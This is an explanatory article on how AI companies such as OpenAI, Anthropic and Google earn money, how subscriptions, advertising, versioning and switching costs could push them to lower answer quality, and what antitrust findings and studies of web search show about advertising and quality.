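# How AI companies earn money from their users, and what this does to product quality and the open web

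## What AI services cost, who pays for them, and what they take from the web

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks for users. The best-known providers, the companies that run the models and offer them to users, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Running the models takes a great deal of computing, and providers recover the cost through subscriptions, metered use, business contracts, advertising and commissions on purchases. In each case, a provider's income depends on something slightly different from how well an answer served the user. Most worries about the quality of AI products stem from this difference. A related worry is that assistants draw on web pages other people wrote, and a good enough answer can make visiting those pages unnecessary.

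### Why an extra answer costs money

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The model handles text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. For every token, the provider's chips work through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 100 trillion operations for a 500-token answer, not counting the work of processing the question.

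Someone writes a web page once, and a server sends the same stored file to everyone who asks for it. Each additional view costs a small fraction of a cent in bandwidth and electricity, so if the page carries an advertisement, nearly all the income from that view is profit. An AI assistant can rarely reuse an answer in this way, because people ask different things in different words. Providers reduce the cost per answer by processing many users' requests together and by storing intermediate results for text that comes up repeatedly, but each answer still costs them money.

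To a first approximation:

cost of an answer = (input tokens × cost per input token) + (output tokens × cost per output token)

At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a short question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs about a third of a cent. An agent, which works through a task in many steps, might call the model 50 times, with 40,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each time. That job would cost $2.25, more than 600 times as much. Twenty dollars would pay for over 5,000 of the short questions or eight of the agent's jobs. Long conversations also raise costs, though to a lesser extent, because the model takes the earlier exchange as input for each new reply. Many models add to the cost by generating long reasoning that the user never sees.

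The choice of model matters as much as the length of the answer. According to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, agents have sharply increased demand for computing, and many businesses have switched to simpler models to limit their bills. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of its strongest version, Sol, and within weeks it cut Luna's price by 80%. If Sol's price stayed the same, Luna then cost one twenty-fifth as much. A gap that wide suggests a provider could save a lot by answering with the smaller model, though prices don't directly show what each model costs to run.

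Training is a separate expense that comes before the first answer and doesn't grow with each new question. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give a rough idea of the proportions. Zitron (2026) published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using leaked documents that the Financial Times also verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, and its cost of revenue, the accounting line for delivering what customers bought, was $7.5 billion. Research and development, which includes training, came to $19.18 billion. For each dollar of revenue, that is about 57 cents on delivery and $1.47 on research and development.

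In these accounts, OpenAI's revenue more than covered the cost of delivery on average, so its overall losses don't show that it loses money on every answer. Profitability varies widely among users. A subscriber who asks three questions a month is very profitable, one who runs agents all day may not be, and a free user brings in nothing unless an advertiser or a merchant pays.

### Where the money comes from

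Providers have five main sources of revenue.

| Source | Who pays | What the provider's income grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | The user, usually a fixed sum each month | Number of subscribers, however much or little each one asks |
| Metered access for developers | Software makers who build on the model, and indirectly their customers | Tokens processed |
| Business contracts | Employers, by the seat, by use or both | Seats, and use beyond what the contract includes |
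| Advertising | Advertisers, while users give their attention | Ads shown or clicked |
| Commissions | Usually the merchant, as a share of the sale | Purchases made through the assistant |

Revenue sources differ a good deal between AI companies. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from token usage and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its customers are largely businesses. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted 11,900 customers who each pay it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

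Consumer subscriptions drove OpenAI's early growth and still made up about 60% of its revenue in early 2026, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Sacra, an investment research firm, now attributes more than half of OpenAI's revenue to business customers. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's business revenue was growing faster than the rest over the summer. OpenAI is also adding other sources of revenue. ChatGPT carries advertising, and in November 2026 OpenAI began a limited release of ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for US Pro subscribers, as Sacra reported.

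Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In December 2026 it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes seats that employers buy, so it isn't comparable with the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI announced in February. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* also reported 9 million paying business users in February. Together, the two groups made up about 6.5% of the 900 million weekly users at that time, compared with a little over 8% in December.

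The paying share was lower still in July 2025, at around 5%. OpenAI was then projecting 8.5% by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). Even if the company reaches that figure years early, it will spend money each week answering questions from more than a billion people who don't pay directly.

### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

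On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main results for the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times that of the same months of 2025. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion. Operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

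The same filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 on a note that converts into $100 worth of shares, and the shares then rise to $500. The company must record the note at about $500 and book the extra $400 as a loss, even though it will hand over shares, not cash. The real cost falls on existing shareholders, who end up with a smaller share of a more valuable company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, traced another $8.8 billion to similar accounting for agreements to buy notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable based on its cash flow. That is fair for the first half if cash is the measure, but Anthropic still had a small operating loss under ordinary accounting.

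Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell sharply relative to its revenue, then rose again. Parekh calculated that the company spent $2.51 for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company mainly blamed computing capacity on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity on long ones, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

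Long contracts are cheaper, but they bind the buyer. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, were roughly $800 billion in the October filing and $895.4 billion in the November one. 吕 explained that about $213.8 billion of this may not fall due, because it depends on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or can be terminated before the arrangement starts. But Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, by value, of $630 billion in contracts listed in the October filing. It must pay for that capacity even if customers don't use it.

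MarketWatch put the payments Anthropic must make by the end of September 2027 at $69.8 billion. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over four quarters, and these payments alone would use up all of it. However, it held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

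OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second, while its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures come from press reports on what the company told investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). By these figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in, down from $2.50 the quarter before. Its run rate, recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI has also committed to about $665 billion of computing purchases through 2030, by 张's count, and internally forecasts that it will break even no earlier than 2029 or 2030.

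The two companies' sales are hard to compare because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Dina also noted this difference. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the accounting could explain a fair part of its lead in sales, but not the difference in losses. Unlike either company, Google can pay for AI answers out of an established search advertising business.

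### The older bargain of the open web

Providers buy computing under contract. They acquired most of their other main input, text, by copying it from the web.

Search engines had been copying the web for decades before that. They use crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find, and build an index from the copies. When someone searches, the engine uses the index to show a list of links, each with a line or two from the page, and sells advertising beside the list. The listed sites get referral traffic, meaning visitors who arrive through links on another service. They can show those visitors ads, sell them subscriptions or simply have them as readers.

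Websites and search engines never formally agreed to this bargain. A site could place a file named robots.txt on its server to ask crawlers to stay away, and the major search engines generally complied. Few sites that wanted readers did so, because a page outside the index was nearly impossible to find. Publishers could tolerate the exchange because search engines showed only about two lines of the page they had copied, which seldom satisfied readers, so they clicked. Some content, such as weather forecasts and sports scores, was always an exception because the results page could supply the whole answer.

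AI services copy pages for two further purposes. A provider may train a model on them, and the model can then explain a subject without fetching a page. Or the provider may fetch pages when a user asks a question and have the model write an answer from them, with or without links. In both cases the site still pays to write the page and serve the crawler, but readers no longer need to make the visits that used to repay those costs. Some publishers have since negotiated payment. The others are repaid only when people still click through to their sites.

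### Extraction, and three meanings of "worse"

Revenue extraction means taking more money, attention or personal data from users without giving them more. Charging $20 for a month of answers that costs $15 to produce is an ordinary sale, and so is charging more for a model that needs ten times the computing. Raising prices only to cover a higher chip bill isn't extraction either, since the provider keeps nothing extra. But a provider is extracting revenue if it quietly moves subscribers to a weaker model, leaves the price alone and keeps the savings. This would be hard to spot from outside, because providers rarely publish what an answer costs them.

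List prices give little sign of extraction so far. ChatGPT's main subscription has stayed at $20 a month since February 2023, as 张 observed. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Prices don't show changes in quality, however. Heavy losses don't show whether extraction is happening either. A company can lose billions overall and still exploit particular users, and large fixed costs give it more reason to try, though that isn't evidence that it has.

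Complaints that a product has become "worse" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that a product has become worse, someone has to run the same test on the same service at two different times, which is awkward when the provider replaces the model every few months.

An AI service may be worse than what its provider could offer at the same price, even if it improves every year. Nobody outside the company has seen that alternative, so the useful evidence comes from internal documents or from experiments in which a company removes advertising for some users and keeps it for others.

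An AI service may also treat one group of users worse than another, for example by giving free users a lower-quality service than subscribers. Providers often do this openly, and it doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, since subscribers' fees may fund the free service.

The answers can differ for a single product. Suppose a provider moves its free users to a new small model that beats their old one on every test, and gives its subscribers a much larger model on the same day. The free service is now better than before but worse than the paid one. It may also be worse than the provider could afford to give away, depending on the cost of inference and what the provider earns from free users.

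## When lowering quality pays: the economic theory

A provider that lowers the quality of its answers saves computing costs immediately but may lose users later. Whether this is profitable depends on which users care about quality, how easily they can leave and who pays for the service. Economists studied these questions in markets such as software, banking and broadcasting long before chatbots existed, and several recent models of AI providers build on that work.

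### The customer who is only just willing to pay

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed how a monopoly chooses quality as well as price. If it charges everyone the same price, its choice of quality depends on how much the marginal customer, who finds the product barely worth buying, would pay for an improvement. Suppose a better model would cost a provider $3 more per subscriber each month. Subscribers would pay $6 more for it on average, but the least interested would pay only $1 more. To keep them all, the provider can raise its price by only $1, so it doesn't improve the model.

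Let P(x, q) be the price at which the firm can sell x subscriptions of quality q, and let P_q be the rise in that price from a small improvement. C_q is the cost of making the improvement for everyone. The firm improves quality until

x · P_q(x, q) = C_q

For customers and firm taken together, the right stopping point is

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv = C_q

The first formula multiplies the marginal customer's valuation of an improvement by the number of customers, while the second adds up what each customer would pay for it. For a given number of customers, quality is therefore too low when the average valuation exceeds the marginal customer's, and too high when the reverse is true. Spence attributed the failure to a lack of information, because prices don't show how much the firm's more committed customers value quality. A regulator would need the same information to correct the problem.

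The theory predicts that AI providers will neglect whatever only their committed users value. A lawyer who would stay at twice the price may depend on accuracy across long documents, while someone unsure about subscribing tries a few short questions. But hesitant customers might also compare benchmark scores, and a provider would then spend more on benchmarks than its existing users would like. Using Spence's condition to determine which of these happens requires data on what each group would pay.

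### Bargains first, higher prices later

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, effort or stored data by moving to a rival. Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory in the 1980s, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys it. The survey's simplest model has two identical firms, one customer and two periods, and neither firm can commit to a future price. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer's switching cost is s.

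In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than c₂, and switching would cost the customer another s. The firm that already has the customer can therefore charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms expect this, so they compete for the customer at the start until the first price falls to c₁ − s. If serving the customer costs $10 each period and switching costs $6, the customer pays $4 in the first period and just under $16 in the second.

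The total is $20, the same as without any switching cost, so a cheap start followed by a markup doesn't prove that customers overpay. Farrell and Klemperer don't think real markets usually work this well. Customers buy too much while the price is low and too little afterwards. Firms may spend their expected gains on marketing instead of passing them on to customers, and they have less reason to compete for each other's customers. On balance, the two economists think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

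Worse service at an unchanged price has much the same effect as a price rise. The theory therefore predicts good models and generous limits while AI providers compete for new users, then worse service once switching has become difficult. A provider that offers everyone the same plan can't worsen service for existing users without also deterring new ones, which delays the second stage. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm with many existing customers gives more weight to profiting from them, so the temptation to lower quality should increase as a provider's growth slows. OpenAI's losses would fit the first stage, but a firm with high costs and no intention of lowering quality later could report the same losses.

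### Advertising as a price paid in annoyance

Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole (2003) studied two-sided markets, in which a platform serves two groups that need each other, such as cardholders and shops. The platform chooses both its total charge and how to divide it between the two groups. If each user brings in $2 a month from advertisers, the platform can subtract that $2 from the monthly cost of serving the user, and the platform's best price for that user may be zero.

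Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate (2005) applied similar reasoning to broadcasting. Viewers of free television put up with ads instead of paying. Showing an ad benefits society as a whole if the advertiser and its new customers gain more than the viewers lose in annoyance. A broadcaster instead compares the revenue from another ad with the revenue it loses when viewers switch off. It can therefore show too many ads. It can also show too few, because if it is the only one that can reach certain viewers, it may limit ads to keep their price high.

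On this view, ads in a free assistant aren't in themselves degradation, since many people would rather see ads than pay $20 or go without. The predicted ad load, meaning the share of answers that carry an ad, rises with the price of ads and falls as users become more willing to leave.

An example with invented figures shows how much that readiness matters. A user gets 300 answers a month, each ad earns $0.01, and serving the user costs $0.50 a month. With ads on a share a of the answers, monthly profit is 3a − 0.5. Each month a share 0.02 + ka² of users leaves, where k measures how strongly ads drive people away. A user stays for 1 / (0.02 + ka²) months on average, so

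lifetime profit = (3a − 0.5) / (0.02 + ka²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3ka² − ka − 0.06 = 0, and the best ad load is

a = [1 + √(1 + 0.72/k)] / 6

When k is 0.2, putting ads on every answer would raise monthly departures from 2% to 22%, and the best ad load is about 0.52. If lock-in lowers k to 0.05, the best ad load rises to about 0.82. Once k falls to 0.03, the provider does best with an ad on every answer.

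| Share of answers with ads | Profit per month | Lifetime profit if k = 0.2 | Lifetime profit if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $0.10 | $3.57 | $4.55 |
| 0.40 | $0.70 | $13.46 | $25.00 |
| 0.52 | $1.06 | $14.31 | $31.62 |
| 0.82 | $1.96 | $12.69 | $36.55 |
| 1.00 | $2.50 | $11.36 | $35.71 |

Impatience has nearly the same effect as lock-in. A manager who counts only the first twelve months of profit from each new user would choose an ad load of about 0.86, even with k at 0.2. Cheaper computing lowers the best ad load. If serving a user cost $0.10 a month instead of $0.50, the best ad load at k = 0.2 would fall from 0.52 to 0.35, because each month the user stays would be worth more.

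Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, built a fuller model of this kind. For each question from a non-subscriber, the provider decides whether to attach an ad. Ads bring in money now, while ad-free answers make the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The best policy is to show an ad only if its immediate revenue exceeds the future value that an ad-free answer would have added. That means fewer ads when rivals are stronger or the provider gives future revenue more weight. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads every time brought in more revenue at first, but left fewer active users and subscribers. The researchers assumed that ads drive users away, so the simulation illustrates their argument but can't confirm it. Their main model also treats subscribers as permanent, so it leaves out the people a provider might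 be most tempted to exploit.

### Making the cheap version worse on purpose

Most providers sell several plans, a practice called versioning, which gives a firm a reason to lower quality even when doing so saves no money. Suppose a professional values the full model at $50 a month, a casual user values it at $20, and serving them costs nothing. If the provider sells only the full model, it earns the most by charging $50 and losing the casual user.

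Now the provider adds a limited version worth $22 to the professional and $15 to the casual user, and charges $15 for it. The professional could gain $7 by taking the cheap plan, so the full model can't cost more than $43, and income is $58. Then the provider degrades the limited version until both users value it at only $12, and charges $12. The professional no longer gains anything by switching to it, so the full model can cost $50 again, and income rises to $62. Degrading the cheap plan doesn't save the provider any money, but it lets the provider charge more for the full model because the alternative is worse.

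Mussa and Rosen, in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), worked out the general case for goods that cost more to make at higher quality. All buyers choose from the same list of qualities and prices. Let θ be a buyer's taste for quality, with distribution F and density f. The monopolist raises the quality meant for that buyer until its marginal cost equals

θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

The subtracted term is the income the firm loses because improving its cheaper versions forces it to charge keener buyers less. If buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and quality q costs q²/2, the efficient quality for each buyer is θ, but the monopolist supplies 2θ − 1. A buyer at 0.75 gets 0.5, buyers below 0.5 get nothing, and only the keenest buyer gets the efficient quality.

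Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee (1996) showed that a firm may even pay to damage a finished product. In one of their cases, IBM added components to a laser printer to slow it from ten pages a minute to five. They also showed that damage can leave everyone better off if it lets the firm serve people it would otherwise have priced out, such as the casual user above, who gets a poor product instead of none.

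AI plans mix the two kinds of versioning. A smaller model on the free plan uses less computing power, so much of the difference in quality may reflect cost. A provider that withholds a feature that costs it almost nothing to provide is doing what IBM did. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart without the provider's cost figures.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, modelled a seller whose costs depend only on the quality of its best version, which it can then copy or degrade for free. Banning degraded versions would give more buyers the undamaged product, but the seller would invest less in its quality. Competition also leaves fewer people with degraded versions and makes the best version worse than a monopolist's, because no seller can charge for a quality that a rival can also supply. These assumptions fit the cost of training an AI model better than the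 cost of running it.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopolist that combines versioning with advertising, choosing the answer quality, ad load and price of each plan. In the model, ads make answers less useful, and better answers make ads more valuable. Adding ads to a subscription business can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none, and some of them gain. Everyone on the middle plans, which carry some ads, or on the ad-free premium plan is worse off than under subscriptions alone. The middle plans get worse, which gives premium users a poorer alternative, so the provider charges them more for the same service.

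The same model doesn't give a simple case for banning ads. At one set of values, total consumer benefit, in arbitrary units, was 0.049 with ads capped at 78% of the maximum, 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. At other values, where some people still receive no useful service, even a slight cap on ads hurts consumers overall. When computing gets cheaper, the provider improves quality and either reduces ads or leaves them unchanged, and no user ends up worse off. Much of this depends on the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable. Ji and colleagues infer this from how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI describe their advertising, but acknowledge that the descriptions don't establish it. The provider in the model also has no direct competitors.

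### Enshittification

The writer and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" in 2022 for a sequence he saw in online platforms. A platform first treats users well, often at a loss, until they find it hard to leave. It then makes the service worse for users to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. When those customers also depend on the platform, it takes as much as it can from both groups and leaves just enough value to keep them there.

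The first steps follow from switching costs and two-sided markets. Doctorow also explains why companies that always had a motive to lower quality didn't act on it earlier. He names four constraints: competitors that users can switch to, regulators who punish abuse, tools that let users help themselves, such as ad blockers and compatible apps, and employees who refuse to worsen the product. In his account, platforms decay when these constraints weaken.

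A common objection is that Doctorow describes a pattern without predicting when it occurs. If a platform still serves its users well, anyone can say it is in the first stage, so no observation counts against the theory. People also use "enshittification" for different processes. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) applies it to CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, where creators earn a virtual currency that encourages sensational content. Doctorow had in mind companies under pressure from investors.

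The constraints partly answer the objection, because people can observe them. If a merger removes a rival or a new rule makes data easier to move, quality should change in a predictable direction. In the ad-load example, a good rival raises k, and a regulator could cap a directly. But Doctorow doesn't say how weak a constraint must be before quality declines, so his account can't be used to date the decline of any particular AI service. Web search has a much longer record of advertising, so it offers a better chance to test the sequence.

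### Can AI users leave?

Assistants increasingly remember past conversations, preferences and files. Long-standing users therefore get answers that fit them better, while a rival has to start without that history. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that such memory raises switching costs and, over time, the leading firms' market share. Switching is also psychologically harder for users who have shared intimate details. Giving users the right to move their data would weaken the effect. This is still a hypothesis, with no measurements to support it.

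There is some evidence that users become attached to particular models. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the #Keep4o protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model. One user wrote of a companion built on it, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users could not take the model to another company, so they could only protest to OpenAI. Protesters are probably much more attached than ordinary users.

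*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. The majority may rely on one assistant because it is hard to leave or because they like it best. Zou, who works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, raises both explanations, and the usage figures alone can't settle which is right.

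Switching providers is much easier for software developers. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested the price of moving a long history from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen one. When neither provider had the history in a cache, the new provider was 44% to 47% cheaper than the old one, so the move carried no price penalty. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, so an incumbent that has cached the history still has an advantage. The test covered only one pair of models and assumed that the customer holds a copy of the history. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can take over the work of migration, such as converting data and testing connections. Customers would still find it hard to leave if they couldn't export their history or if their partners refused to move with them.

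Businesses seem to fall between consumers and developers in how readily they switch providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Companies rarely replace a provider, but they add others and move their spending, so there can be a good deal of competition even when the switching rate is low.

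Switching is fastest on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can change models by editing one line of code. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly use several models at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed the marketplace from 2024 to 2026 and found that a leading model version typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival companies took four fifths of the lost share. The market was growing about twelvefold in a year, so a version could lose share without losing much revenue. These buyers are unusually ready to switch, and the sample leaves out the providers' own consumer apps, where stored memory matters most.

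Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a provider can lower quality, even for users who are less likely to switch. If a free plan becomes worse than an open model that other companies host cheaply, some users will move. The limit isn't exact, because hosting costs money and a downloaded model doesn't come with the user's stored history.

### Can users tell?

The switching-cost models in Farrell and Klemperer's survey assume that customers know the quality of every firm's product before they buy. AI users often can't judge quality even after using the product. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a point of tax law usually can't tell a careful answer from a plausible wrong one. Economists call such products credence goods. The usual example is car repair, where the customer relies on the seller to say both what is wrong and whether the work fixed it. Billing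 raises a similar problem, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines the incentive for providers that charge by the token to misreport the number of tokens.

In the ad-load formula, a can also stand for hidden cuts in quality that save money, such as using a weaker model for some answers. If users react to only a quarter of the cuts, k falls from 0.2 to 0.05, as it did under lock-in. The provider would then cut quality far more, even if nothing made it hard for users to leave. Users can react more easily to visible ads than to hidden cuts, so a provider under pressure to earn more might prefer the cuts.

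Being able to change the settings helps only people who can judge the options. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sells reasoning by the token and sets a default amount, which the user can accept or change, or the user can leave. In the model, the default affects how much reasoning the user gets only if the user values the convenience of not adjusting it. This result assumes the user can work out how much accuracy the extra tokens add. A person who can't tell whether more reasoning improved the answer has little basis for choosing a different setting.

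Some tasks make it harder to check a model's output than others. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but someone who needs a translation often can't read one of the two languages. On OpenRouter, leading models lost half their share of programming use in about nine weeks but showed no such decline in translation. Easier checking could explain part of that difference. Translation may also have been good enough already that most buyers had little reason to try a newer model.

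## What web search shows about advertising and quality

Search engines have sold advertising since the 1990s. Two of the people who later profited most from this arrangement had warned against it.

### The founders' warning

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Brin and Page described the Google prototype they had built as doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which ranked high because of the links pointing to it. They argued that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

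Brin and Page also thought that a search engine could earn more from ads when its results were poor. A major search engine of the time didn't show a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. The better the engine, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, although companies that have a new product or want to win a rival's customers will always want to advertise. The airline example is an anecdote, and Brin and Page didn't show that the search company left the page out on purpose.

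"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine," the 1998 paper in which Sergey Brin and Larry Page presented Google, warns most strongly about hidden bias. One search engine, OpenText, reportedly sold the top places in its results, and after an uproar it ceased to be viable. But an engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and hardly anyone would be able to tell. The paper calls for a transparent search engine run by academics. Google became a company that same year and began selling search ads in 2000.

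### What the court found about Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained two monopolies, one in general web search and one in the text ads on search results pages. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google handled nearly 90% of US searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. In 2021 Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion to be the default search engine in their products, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined.

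Much of the ruling concerns ad prices. Google runs an auction for text ads on each search. In simplified form, it scores each ad by multiplying the bid per click by the predicted chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 with a 10% chance of a click, and another bids $3 with a 5% chance. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.15, so the first advertiser wins and pays $1.50 per click.

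The court described several "knobs" Google could use to raise that price. One, called squashing, brings the runner-up's score closer to the winner's. If Google treats the second ad's chance of a click as 8%, that ad scores 0.24 and the winner pays $2.40, even though neither advertiser has changed its bid. Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal changes in auction prices, and it didn't consider rivals' prices. The court concluded that Google had profitably charged more than it could have in a competitive market.

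Advertisers also got a worse product. The US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides with quotations from the ruling, gives two examples. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches on which their ads appeared, and it stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which places ads on searches related to the words they chose. This looks like the last stage of Doctorow's sequence.

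There is less evidence that Google exploited the people who search. The most striking example is a 2020 internal study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. The court treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a company with serious rivals would expect to lose customers if it made its product worse.

The study shows that Google could have lowered quality without losing money, but not that it did. The court called Google the highest-quality search engine in the industry, but also found that the default contracts had weakened the incentive to invest and innovate. Steady revenue also doesn't prove that users would have been unharmed, because someone who gets poor results may search again and see a second set of ads.

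In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but limited its contracts for search and AI apps. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described these limits as modest. Google may still pay for default placement. The final judgment runs for six years and requires Google to share parts of its search data with some competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

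Both sides have appealed, so a higher court may still overturn some of this. Google argues that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most ad revenue (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants the appeals court to keep the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

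### A year of product-review searches

Complaints that search has become worse are often about the unpaid results. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues examined these results for product review searches. They compiled 7,392 queries, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", and collected the top 20 unpaid results for each from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that searches a fixed collection of popular web pages with a simple, older ranking method.

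The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something there. They also sorted the most frequent websites by type.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent websites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

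Only 2.35% of the pages in ChatNoir's whole collection had affiliate links. Some of the difference is natural, since the searches were for reviews, which often carry these links. But the links were also more common near the top of the commercial engines' results. For most of the year, pages on Google had on average about 0.2 fewer affiliate links with each step down the ranking. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and more repetitive.

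Bevendorff and colleagues found a correlation of −0.99 between rank and affiliate links, but they first averaged all the pages at each rank, which removes nearly all the variation between individual pages. The relationship is therefore weaker than the figure suggests, and it can't be used to predict where a particular page will rank. Affiliate links also may not be what raises a page's ranking, because a site that earns commissions has both the money and the motive to improve its ranking in other ways.

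Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. After the August and September 2022 updates, several spam sites disappeared from the results, and the pages with the most affiliate links had fewer of them. Updates in February and April 2023 had similar but smaller effects. Affiliate pages slowly regained their places between updates, but Google still had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%.

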